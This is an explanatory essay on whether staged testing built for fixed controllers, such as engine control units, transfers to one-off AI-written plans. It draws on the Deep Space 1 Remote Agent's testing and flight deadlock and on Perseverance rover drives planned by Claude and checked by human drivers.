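# Whether staged testing built for fixed controllers transfers to one-off AI plans

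## Staged testing of controllers and what changes with one-off plans

Engineers who write software for machines usually test it in stages, starting with a simulation on a desktop computer and ending with supervised live use. The software moves to the next stage only after passing the one before. Such a series is a test ladder, and each stage is a rung. Higher rungs cost more and generally have more fidelity, meaning that they reproduce the behaviour of the real system and its surroundings more closely.

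Test ladders suit controllers, which are programs that apply the same fixed rule to their inputs on every run. For example, identical copies of the software in a car's engine control unit run in every car of that model for years, so a few weeks of testing justify trust in an enormous number of runs. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a program, written for one task in one situation, such as a rover's drive for the coming day. The planner is the system that writes the plan, whether a search program or an AI model, and the executor is the software and hardware that carry it out. Many plans run only once. The effort of testing such a one-off plan can't be spread over later runs, and there is often no time to test it.

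### An engine control unit on the ladder

One example of a fixed controller is the software that sets the target for how much air enters a diesel engine's cylinders on each stroke. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues explain in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the control unit usually reads a base value from a map, a look-up table over the engine's operating points, and then corrects it for factors such as temperature, air pressure and acceleration. If the target is too low, the engine makes soot and loses power; if it is too high, nitrogen oxides rise and the turbocharger is strained. Engineers have to redo the map whenever they change the engine's hardware, but it stays fixed once they release it.

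| Rung | What is real | What is simulated or held back |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; the control rule is itself a model | Controller and engine |
| Software-in-the-loop | The controller's code | Control computer and engine |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The control computer, with its operating system, drivers and connections | Engine and the rest of the car, in real time |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car | Traffic and other surroundings |
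| Shadow mode | Car, road and live sensor readings | The controller's outputs go to a log and nowhere else |
| Limited live use | Everything | Nothing, though supervisors restrict where, when and in how many cars the controller runs |

"In the loop" refers to feedback. The controller's output changes the engine, and the engine's response is the controller's next input. A fixed list of inputs is therefore a poor test. Großmann, Makedonski and colleagues point out that proper test data for a control unit must include feedback from both the surroundings and the unit itself.

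At the model stage, engineers look for mistakes in the rule. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) lists rapid oscillation, a sudden short pulse and growth without limit among the warning signs in an output signal. The model uses floating-point arithmetic, and engineers keep its results as reference values for later stages. The generated code then replaces the model and uses the target processor's fixed-point arithmetic, in which a number can become too large for the space reserved for it. Faults of this kind are common. *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects* (2016) reports that interviews at one of the companies studied turned up 15 technical defects, mainly run-time failures such as overflows, which the abstract model had hidden from its developers. Some teams also run the code on the real processor,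 chiefly to catch faults that the compiler introduces, but Arrieta notes that many skip this stage.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real control computer against a simulated machine in real time. MathWorks' *Validation and Verification for System Development* classes the software and processor rungs as not real-time and this one as hard real-time, so a late answer now counts as a failure. The computer also runs other tasks, and messages travel over real connections. Different people may also do the testing. In *Model-based Fault Classification for Automotive Software* (2022), the unit arrives from a supplier as a black box, and test engineers compare its time-stamped messages with a separate model of the requirements, which a different company wrote. That separation helps to expose assumptions that the developers never wrote down. Södling, Ekbom and colleagues (2016), in *From Model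 to Rig*, took a Volvo truck's headlight software from model to hardware rig and found inconsistent assumptions about the types of signal values and the internal logic of neighbouring systems.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a partial exception to the idea that fidelity rises steadily from stage to stage. The simulated engine has to keep up with a real computer, and a detailed engine simulation is too slow. *Towards a Stronger Simulation Support for Engine Control Design* (Albrecht, Grondin and colleagues, 2007) therefore uses three versions of its simulator: a reference version, a faster fixed-step version and a simplified real-time one. At the extreme, a fluid-dynamics simulation of the combustion chamber could cover only a few engine cycles in the available computing time. Adding the real computer to a test may therefore mean using a less realistic engine model, so skipping earlier stages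 to save time may leave out checks that the later stage doesn't repeat.

Whole-vehicle testing uses the real engine again. *From Code to Road* (2026) distinguishes between driving the car on physical ground and running it on a laboratory test bench, which takes less space and makes runs easier to repeat. In both cases, the real valves and turbocharger respond to the controller's commands, with whatever lag and wear they have, and conflicts between control units can appear for the first time.

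In shadow mode, the new controller receives live inputs while the old one continues to run the engine. This exposes the new controller to conditions nobody thought to write a test for, such as a faulty sensor on a cold mountain road. But the loop is open because the new controller's outputs don't affect the engine, so its errors can't feed back into the next reading and grow as they would in real use. Limited live use closes the loop, and rare or slow faults can surface there. Some researchers base the size of each step on the record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which ties staged deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead. Exposure stays small early on, and the estimate tightens as safe operation accumulates.

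### What a passed rung leaves behind

Each stage of testing reveals faults in the item under test, checks the simulator used in the stage below, and adds failure-free runs that support a claim about how often the item will fail. Nobody needs to separate these results for a fixed controller, because they all stay useful for as long as the controller does. They do need to be separated for a one-off plan, because some stay useful longer than others.

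Correcting a bad value in the air map improves every later run, while correcting a bad step in a one-off plan improves only one. Fixing the cause of a bad step can help later plans too if the cause lies in the compiler, executor, planner or specification, since later plans will also use these. Many of the people interviewed for *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects* blamed technical defects on defects in the process, a category that included incomplete or incorrect specifications. Much of the lasting value of testing a single plan therefore depends on whether anyone traces its faults back to their source.

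Checking the simulator transfers to one-off plans much better. In *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins*, Dingler and Boenke (2026) had an AI coding model write a simulated processor. They ran each instruction on the new simulator and on a trusted reference simulator, compared the registers and flags, and fed the differences back to the model until the two agreed. Any later program can run on the resulting simulator. At the level of the whole vehicle, *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) describes a vehicle-in-the-loop platform whose developers assessed it by comparing its virtual results with results on real roads.

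But comparing a simulator with the real machine supports its use only in the conditions compared. Albrecht and colleagues calibrated one diesel combustion model on 25 operating conditions, at 1,500, 2,100 and 2,500 revolutions per minute. A controller for that engine will mostly stay in or near those conditions. A new plan may well take its machine into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator, which will still return an answer, with no sign that it is less reliable.

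Statistical confidence is the most fragile of the three. If an item fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30. The limit is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists apply the same bound to side effects that never appeared in a trial, since their absence does not show that the risk is zero.

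The bound holds only under two conditions, which test engineers often fail to meet. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each test case must occur in testing with the same probability as in real operation. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 trials are slight variations on 30 situations, the effective value of n could be as low as 30, which would raise the bound to one failure in ten.

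A good record applies only to the exact version of the software that produced it. After the software fails and its makers fix the fault, they can restart the count from zero, or they can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix made no difference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that the second option is more conservative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* reviews other work that applies evidence from before a change to the period after it, by assuming that the change was an improvement or by using prior confidence that the software is free of faults.

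Neither assumption seems to apply between two plans, because tomorrow's plan has a different job and isn't a repaired version of today's. It has no record of its own before execution. A single clean run would rule out only failure rates above 95%, and by then the plan has already been executed, so the information is no longer useful. A team can run the plan many times in simulation under varied conditions, and 3/n then bounds its failure rate in the simulator. How well that bound applies to the real machine depends on the simulator check, which is a good reason to value that check more for plans than for controllers.

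### The cost per run

Suppose a full ladder of staged tests takes 600 hours. If a controller runs 100,000 times, that is about 22 seconds of testing per run. At 1,000 runs it is 36 minutes per run, and at 100 runs it is six hours. A plan that runs once needs all 600 hours, or 25 days of testing around the clock, and somebody may need that plan the same day. The testing time per run therefore depends on how often the plan will run again.

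The 600 hours is a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic, but the time spent on real staged testing does add up quickly. Arrieta cites a case in which 20 realistic simulated tests took about 8.2 hours, roughly 25 minutes each, and another in which the simulation ran at a tenth of real speed. Engineers repeat such tests several times at every stage as they make changes. For the hardware stage, *FaultGene* (2026), a paper on generating tests for driving software, allows two minutes to set up each scenario and ten to run it. At that rate, one rig can run 3,000 scenarios in 600 hours. If all of them pass and all are independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 6,000 hours.

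Faster test stages would help, and virtual control units like the one Dingler and Boenke prototyped are meant to shorten the wait for scarce hardware. Their prototype includes the processor but leaves most of the unit's other components for later. Even if testing took a tenth of the time, a single plan would still need 60 hours.

A more promising use of the 600 hours is to test the planner, which outlasts any single plan. The planner can go through staged testing, as the one on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe did, and if it then writes 100,000 plans, the testing time is back to 22 seconds per plan. This approach, called planner-level validation, tests the planner on many tasks so that people can trust plans that nobody tests individually. It can be combined with a short plan-level test before each plan is executed, and with runtime assurance, in which an independent monitor takes over during execution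 when the system is about to break set limits. The testing time per plan is then its share of the planner's staged testing plus the time its own test takes.

### Why a planner's average can mislead

Validating the planner makes statistical evidence available again, since a planner can have a long record even if none of its plans do. But that record is an average over tasks. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) shows a useful way to break down such an average. It divides the operational profile into subdomains, each with its own share of use, and considers the probability of failure in each. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all subdomains, of the share of use times the failure rate.

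Say that 95% of a planner's tasks are ordinary and fail 1 time in 10,000, while the other 5% are unusual and fail 1 time in 100. The average is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000. An unusual plan is about 17 times riskier than that. The unusual tasks make up a twentieth of the work and cause 84% of the failures.

The average of 6 in 10,000 is the right number for someone who knows nothing about the task at hand. It is also right for whoever is responsible for all the plans together, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. If the share of unusual tasks grows from 5% to 20%, the average rises to about 21 in 10,000 without any change to the planner. The average is wrong for someone who is about to execute a particular plan and can see that the task is unusual.

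A clean test record doesn't solve this problem. If the planner passes 5,000 independent trials, the upper limit on its average failure rate is 6 in 10,000. But only about 250 of those trials will have been unusual tasks, for which the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. Drug-safety specialists make the same calculation separately for age and sex groups. To bring the limit for unusual tasks down to 1 in 10,000, a team would need 30,000 trials of unusual tasks alone, which means either running 600,000 trials drawn from ordinary use or deliberately searching for strange cases. A deliberate search takes far less work, but someone has to know beforehand what makes a task unusual. This seems to be the hardest part of the problem, because tasks that nobody recognises as strange are left among the 95% treated as ordinary.

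### Model, planner, plan and execution

People who build planning systems have their own terms for what needs checking. *Verification and validation meet planning and scheduling* (Bensalem, Havelund and Orlandini, 2014) describes a planning system as one that takes a domain model and a goal, produces a plan to achieve the goal, and usually comes with software to execute and monitor the plan. The domain model describes what the machine can do and how its surroundings behave. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) treat the domain model, the planner, the plan and its execution as separate things to validate. Their planner, MrSPOCK, produced three-month outline plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter.

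An error in the domain model produces plans that are correct according to the model but useless in practice. Engineers can look for such errors by generating many plans and inspecting them, or by model checking, which searches every state the model allows. This search can show that the model allows no bad plan, but the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the model, so model checking works only for models of moderate size. Engineers usually validate the planner by running it on hundreds of combinations of starting state and goal, and it is difficult to tell when those combinations cover enough cases.

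Cesta and colleagues observe that checking a finished plan is much easier than showing that the planner is correct. A checker, which is a program or model separate from the planner, accepts or rejects the plan. The error to worry about is false acceptance, where the checker passes a bad plan. Even a valid plan can fail in execution when conditions arise that nobody could model in advance.

MrSPOCK shows why these are worth keeping separate. Maintenance on the orbiter had to last 90 minutes, and maintenance periods had to be two to five orbits apart. The domain model contained the duration rule, but the spacing rule was in the code of the solver, the part of the planner that searches for a solution. Validating only the domain model would therefore not have tested the spacing rule. A checker that had both rules could catch a breach of either in a finished plan.

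A simulator and a domain model both describe how the machine behaves. If their builders worked from the same mistaken document, a bad plan can pass in simulation because the simulator contains the same error that made the plan bad. Only a later stage of testing that provides a comparison with real behaviour would then reveal the mistake, and that is the stage a hurried project will most want to skip.

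Several projects have had to rely on plans, or on planning software, that changed too fast to go through every stage of testing. Each raises the questions of which stages were still worth running for a single plan, and how much users could infer from the planner's record about its next plan.

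## Deep Space 1: testing the planner because no one could check its plans

In May 1999, NASA put an AI planner in charge of a spacecraft for the first time. The spacecraft was Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, and the software was the Remote Agent, which received goals from Earth and worked out on board how to meet them. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a statement from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts the probe nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth at the time, a distance that takes a radio signal almost seven minutes to travel. Despite the delay, operators could have read and approved each plan, but the experiment aimed to show that the probe could do without them.

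*Remote Agent Experiment*, the project's validation report by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, lists only two goals: spend an hour a day on working out the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner derived everything else from its domain model and other onboard software. The probe worked out its orbit by photographing asteroids. For each photograph it had to point the camera at the asteroid, which could require a long turn, and the engine could not be thrusting. The planner got the choice of asteroids from the navigation software and the length of each turn from the attitude-control software. It then searched for a set of activities that broke no rule, undoing a choice and trying another (backtracking) whenever it hit a dead end. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce on the probe's processor.

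The executor, which the team called the executive, turned each activity into commands and checked that they took effect. A third program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the probe into a harmless standby state and requested a new one. The planner might therefore have to start from a damaged spacecraft at an arbitrary moment, and nobody would read the new plan before it ran.

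Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, give this absence of human intervention as the reason for testing the planner so heavily. They write that a planner can fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding no plan within its time limit. Finding no plan is less dangerous, since the probe could stay in standby indefinitely, but it could easily have ruined an experiment that lasted only a few days.

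The team also limited the damage any failure could do. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault-protection software, would shut the Remote Agent down. Two dangers remained. The Remote Agent could use up memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, so the team tested this by running a script that deliberately consumed those resources. It could also issue an improper command before anything stopped it, so engineers responsible for the probe's subsystems read through the commands from rehearsals of the expected scenario, and software checked them against the flight rules.

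### Seven platforms, with most tests on the cheapest

*Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* (Smith, Millar and colleagues, 1999) explains that the software had to respond to too many situations for engineers to test every path through it, and that realistic test equipment was scarce. The team therefore spread its tests over seven platforms, six on the ground and the spacecraft itself.

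| Platform | Fidelity | Speed relative to the spacecraft | Equipment | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Lowest | 35:1 | Workstations; the team's own simulator | 269, on each of six releases |
| Babybed | Very low | 7:1 | PowerPC processor; the team's own simulator | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| Radbed | Low | 1:1 | Flight-type processor; the team's own simulator | Shared the Babybed's tests |
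| Papabed | Medium | 1:1 | Flight-type processor; the mission's simulators | 10, once |
| Hotbench | High | 1:1 | Spare flight hardware; the mission's simulators | 10, on each of two releases |
| Deep Space 1 Testbed | High | 1:1 | Spare flight hardware; the mission's simulators | 2, on the final release |
| Spacecraft | Highest | 1:1 | The probe | The experiment |

These totals come from Bernard and colleagues, although elsewhere they put the number of Papabed tests at six. Roughly 3,400 test runs took place on the cheap platforms and about 30 on the three more realistic ones. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes this as a pyramid, with many varied situations at the bottom, the most likely faults in the middle, and little more than the expected scenario and some safety and timing checks at the top.

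The speeds in the table appear to compare processors, since the Radbed is listed at only 1:1 even though its simulator could skip idle time, as could the simulators on the two platforms below it. Skipping let the team run a six-day scenario in less than an hour. It didn't speed up the planner, which has no idle time while computing, so planner tests depended on the fast workstations. At 50 to 90 minutes a plan, 269 tests would have taken one flight processor 9 to 17 days. A machine 35 times as fast would need six to twelve hours.

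The Hotbench had to run in real time and was hard to configure, and other teams on the mission also wanted to use it. The team managed only ten tests there in four weeks.

The team relied so much on the least realistic test platforms because the Remote Agent dealt with the rest of the spacecraft only through a fixed set of interfaces. The interfaces and the range of possible replies were the same on every platform, so better platforms gave more realistic replies but no new kinds of reply. If the software handled a report of a stuck camera switch correctly on the Babybed, it should handle the same report correctly in space.

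This is a good argument in the planner's case, because the planner worked like a batch program. It took in a starting state and goals and returned a plan, with almost no dependence on the timing of anything around it. The team also repeated some of the UNIX tests on the Babybed to check this, and the planner behaved the same way.

The argument is weaker for the executive, which ran many tasks at once and depended on when messages arrived. Bernard and colleagues report that problems with the executive's models tended to appear each time the team moved to a more realistic platform. The Remote Agent did not run with the real flight software until November 1998, six months before the experiment, and the team filed 91 problem reports between January and April 1999. Many of the executive's late changes came from details of the flight software that the team had just learned. Identical interfaces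 help only if the people who build the simpler simulator know how the real system behaves.

### Choosing tests from 30 billion combinations

Smith and colleagues described each planning problem by 20 parameters, such as the starting time, the direction the probe was pointing, the health of the camera, the number of asteroids to photograph and the length of turns. Many of these could take a huge number of values, so a test engineer picked a few for each, if possible those at which the planner's behaviour seemed likely to change. The chosen values still allowed about 30 billion combinations, including those that the mission's rules made impossible.

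The team covered the list in two ways. The all-values tests started from a problem the planner could already solve and changed one parameter at a time until every listed value had appeared. If one of these tests failed, the engineer knew which change had caused the failure. The all-pairs tests changed many parameters together so that every pair of values appeared in at least one test. This takes relatively few tests because each one sets all 20 parameters and so covers 190 pairs. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

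The sources differ on how many tests the whole batch contained. Smith and colleagues write 289, but their breakdown adds up to 267: 126 all-pairs tests, 119 all-values tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. They may have counted the interface tests twice, which would give 289. The figure of 269 from Bernard and colleagues is better to use because it is close to the breakdown.

Software judged the results with two checks. The first, a trivial one, was whether the planner had returned a plan in time. For the second, a program loaded the finished plan into a database and compared it with a list of requirements in formal logic. The team wrote these requirements separately from the domain model because, as Smith and colleagues point out, there is little sense in validating a model against itself. Spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of the requirements. Smith and colleagues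 admit that the list could still be incomplete and that an English version could differ from the logic behind it.

| Type of fault | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Changing one thing at a time exposed most of the faults that the two sets found. Changing two things together helped most with faults where the planner ran out of time, probably because that tends to happen when several constraints interfere with each other. Together the two sets found 88% of the known faults that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only half of the known faults in the interfaces and the engine.

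Smith and colleagues suggest that testing triples of values would find even fewer new faults, and that returns probably diminish quickly. That suggestion deserves less weight than the rest of their data, because the 88% is a share of only the faults that somebody found, and a fault that needs three particular values at once is the kind that could be missing from the table.

Each cycle of testing took about six work-weeks. Running the tests and the automated checks took only a tenth of a week, so faster computers would have saved almost no time. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took three weeks, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and reviewing the checkers' output took a week and a half. The checkers could detect a failure but not explain it. Incorrect plans were easier to diagnose than missing ones because the checker identified the offending step. When the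 planner found no plan, an engineer had to read through the record of its search.

Nobody could tell how much of the planner these tests had covered. For ordinary software, engineers can measure what share of the code their tests have run. They learn little from that figure for a planner, because it runs much the same search code for every problem, while the domain model rules that come into play and the conflicts between them vary. Smith and colleagues knew of no measure of coverage for these rules and conflicts and had no time to develop one, so they had no objective figure for the planner's reliability. They couldn't get one from the 3/n bound either, because the team had deliberately picked awkward tests.

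### What the tests missed

According to Nayak and colleagues, formal testing produced most of the 211 planner problem reports of 1998. New faults kept appearing after this testing ended, and in 1999 the team had to consider 22 more changes to the planner. In nearly all cases the planner worked correctly but backtracked so much that it ran out of time.

Part of the trouble was that the tests were based on a wrong guess that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn. Real turns could take over an hour. No method of combining the test values could cover these longer turns, because the list of values didn't include them.

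Managers also changed the requirements in March 1999, two months before the flight. Concerned about temperature, they told the team not to switch the camera off. They also limited thrusting to about 12 hours so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team therefore compressed its six-day scenario into two days. The kinds of goal stayed the same, but the idle time between activities disappeared, so the planner had to backtrack much more. Smith and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the result, writing in one passage that the new scenario exposed no new faults and in another that it caused new failures to find a plan. The second version is probably right, because it agrees with the other accounts of the project.

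This weakness came from testing only variations on the scenarios the team expected to fly. Smith and colleagues later estimated that all-pairs tests over the full range of goals, with 140 parameters at three values each, would need only 175 tests, which is fewer than the team ran. The obstacle was generating the sets of goals automatically and removing the impossible ones.

One fault depended on three quantities together: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of asteroid photography, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. A slow start and a long turn could leave too little time if the session began soon. A single equation describes when this happens, but the all-pairs tests were not based on that equation and could include the bad combination only by luck. The team found the fault by chance while integrating the software.

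### 88 tests for 172,800 starting times

It was too late to repeat the whole batch for the two-day scenario, so the team focused on what would happen if something failed in flight and the executive needed a new plan at an unexpected moment. A new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team adjusted the scenario to prevent the harmful combinations, then looked for a way to test whether this had worked.

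Starting a second later usually leads to the same plan with slightly different times. But at certain moments the plan's structure changes, perhaps because the probe can no longer finish a turn before the next photography session. The team used its knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 of these boundary times by hand. It then wrote 88 tests at, near and between them, or about one for every 2,000 possible starting times. The tests exposed two new faults and showed that the planner would still fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of starting times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

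If the team had picked 88 starting times at random and all had succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 3.4%, much worse than the boundary method's 0.5%. The boundary method did better because it used an understanding of why plans change shape. If that understanding was incomplete and the team missed a 26th boundary, the 0.5% could be wrong. The method also needed the scenario, the model and the code to stop changing, and it covered every plan that might arise from one scenario but none from other scenarios.

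By then the team was reluctant to change any code. From January 1999, a board of senior project members voted on every proposed fix, down to the specific lines. Bernard and colleagues count 66 requests, of which the board refused 18, including six of the last ten. Every fix altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often chose to keep a fault and restrict the scenario so that the fault wouldn't arise, rather than approve a fix and fly software with little evidence behind it. A team can do this only when it controls the tasks its planner will receive.

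### The flight

The original schedule began with a limited live test, a 12-hour scenario in which the executive would carry out a plan made on the ground. This left out the onboard planner, the least trusted component. After an unrelated fault on the probe took up a week and preparations for the asteroid took another, the mission skipped that test and went straight to the two-day scenario with onboard planning.

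The mission's staff were less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of the Remote Agent, so the team had been running an identical copy on the ground to show them what sort of plan to expect. The copy ran on the Papabed testbed with the same navigation and attitude software as the probe's. On 16 May the team rehearsed the first plan under what it believed were flight conditions. On 17 May the planner on the probe backtracked far more than the copy had in the rehearsal. A simple graph of the search made the difference obvious, but for a while nobody could explain it. The resulting plan was correct. The team later discovered that the probe and the Papabed had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one rehearsed.

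Bernard and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. They argue that although the exact set of photographs was new, the planner had handled each kind in testing, and confidence in complex behaviour can grow from confidence in its parts. The episode supports them, but it is only one case. The three-way fault counts against the general claim, because each part was sound and only the combination failed. The episode also shows a limit of the ground copy, which repeats every mistake of the original and forecasts well only when its inputs match. If the extra backtracking had used up the time limit, the rehearsal would have been falsely reassuring.

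The probe then handled a simulated camera fault, made a new plan, photographed asteroids and started its engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, some 20 hours into the run, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched the engine off on time. The fault was in the executive, not the planner. Two of the executive's threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other.

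Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how this deadlock arose. One thread checked a counter for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one. This time, an event occurred in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. The thread missed it, and so never sent the signal that would have prompted the other thread to produce another event. The usual remedy is a critical section, which prevents any interruption between the two steps.

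The fault hadn't appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground or in over 300 hours of system tests. In *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret, who created the executive's programming language, told Bell that a formal proof and days of trials on copies of the flight hardware had made the team very confident. But the formal analysis, which Havelund and colleagues did in 1997 using model checking, had covered only some of the executive's core functions. It found five errors, one of which had exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. The code that failed in flight was in another part of the executive and was written after that analysis ended.

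After the flight, colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tried to find the fault without being told where it was. They picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, modelled them and found the deadlock within a weekend. Some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, so the trial wasn't entirely blind. Still, the method suits this kind of fault, because a model checker goes through every order in which the threads can run, while a test covers only the order that happens to occur. Pecheur, who took part in the search, concluded in a later talk that testing alone is not enough for such faults.

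The executive resembled a fixed controller more than any other component did, and work on its reliability would have benefited every plan. But the team had concentrated its formal tests on the domain models and assumed that the underlying engines would be tested enough in the process. Bernard and colleagues' main lesson is to validate the basic system thoroughly, with formal methods where appropriate, and to spread the cost over several missions.

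### A new scenario but no patch

The Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives when the team stopped it. By Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause of the deadlock and written a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, it designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch on the Papabed. The mission's managers accepted the new scenario but refused the patch, which they felt had not been tested enough. They also considered a second deadlock very unlikely, and the team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if one occurred.

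The run on Friday 21 May succeeded. A message about the engine's state never reached the Remote Agent, so its record of the engine was wrong, but the error turned out to be harmless. JPL announced the result in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a new plan after a failure, so the experiment could meet all of them despite a deadlock that week.

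Nayak and colleagues find the managers' caution about the patch unsurprising but their ready acceptance of the new scenario remarkable. The managers treated running a new scenario on the existing software as safer than running an old one on patched software. That was reasonable because the new scenario used activities the software had carried out many times in testing, so the existing test record still partly applied. The patched version had almost no record, and the patch changed how threads wait for each other, where a mistake can easily cause another deadlock.

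But the estimate that a second deadlock was very unlikely is doubtful, because it relied on ground tests that the flight had just given reason to distrust. If the deadlock was equally likely in any hour on the ground or in space, one case in about 320 hours implies a risk of roughly 2% for a six-hour run. If only the 20 hours in space are relevant, the risk is about 25%. A single event can't settle which figure is closer, but Havelund and colleagues note that the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the operating environment, which favours the higher figure. The stronger defence of the decision is that everyone knew a deadlock would block the plan but leave the probe healthy, and the team had a procedure ready.

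The overnight tests were also imperfect evidence for the decision, because they ran the new scenario with the patched code and the probe flew it with the old code. The project's history also shows that keeping the software unchanged isn't enough to make a new task safe. The move from six days to two kept the same types of goal but still caused the planner to run out of time.

Test results are therefore evidence about a particular version of the software on a particular range of tasks, and changing either can weaken that evidence. It is hard to judge how large a change is. Compressing a schedule looked minor but mattered a great deal. The patch may have been a safe change of a few lines, but nobody could show that in one night. The team had no measure of planner coverage, so the managers had to judge the six-hour scenario by how familiar it looked. Such a measure could at least have let the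 team check whether the scenario relied on combinations of rules that earlier tests had never reached.

The formal testing took four half-time engineers six months, or one person-year. The flight used only a handful of plans, far fewer than the 100,000 over which staged testing of a planner comes to little work per plan. The planning engine could be reused on other missions, but each would need its own domain model and therefore a new set of tests.

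## Perseverance: simulating each AI-planned drive before it is sent

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, and its drivers on Earth test every route before they send it. The Remote Agent's plans, by contrast, could run without anyone reading them first. Perseverance's drivers had been testing routes for almost five years when an AI model first wrote the routes, in December 2025, so the AI's plans went through a test that already existed.

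### An ordinary planning day

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so nobody can steer a rover live. Drivers instead write a route as a series of waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions, and find out later how the drive went. Each route suits one stretch of ground on one day, so rover routes were one-off plans long before AI wrote any.

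*Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes how the rover's drivers plan a route. A driver clicks waypoints onto a 3D map, and a program turns each leg of the route into commands. A simulator called SSim then runs the commands through the rover's own flight software on an ordinary workstation. SSim starts from elevation maps of the terrain and the rover's latest settings and recorded state, which comprise several hundred thousand variables. It returns the messages the flight software would send and the movements the rover would make. The driver then adjusts the route and simulates it again. The team runs about 60 simulations in a planning day, at around 20 seconds each, for a total of about 20 minutes of computing.

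This is software-in-the-loop testing, and routes don't normally go through a more realistic stage of testing before they reach Mars. The team has a test vehicle on Earth, but uses it to check the driving and arm functions of the flight software, which executes the plans. These more resource-intensive tests were therefore used for software that changed much less often than the plans. Between the landing and October 2022, the rover received four software updates and attempted 163 drives.

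Simulation was also only one part of testing each plan. Perseverance has roughly 800 flight rules, which forbid commands that could harm the rover or interrupt its work. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that when the rover landed, software checked only about 60 of these rules and people checked most of the rest by hand.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

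For two drives, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, choose the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a single prompt was not enough, so the engineers first gave the model data and experience they had collected from years of driving.

Claude then analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera in orbit around Mars, together with slope data from elevation models. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path among them in ten-metre segments. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the earlier Spirit and Opportunity rovers. It also critiqued the route and revised the waypoints. This review could catch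 a badly placed waypoint, but it relied on the same orbital data, so it had little chance of finding a hazard that was hard to see from orbit.

The engineers ran the commands through a simulation and reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes and gives one example, from a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Photographs from the rover's cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL writes that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which can't be quite right if the drivers had photographs that Claude didn't.

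This edit came from new information about the ground that neither the model's self-review nor a check of its commands would have supplied. It is unknown whether the rover could have handled the corridor on the original route.

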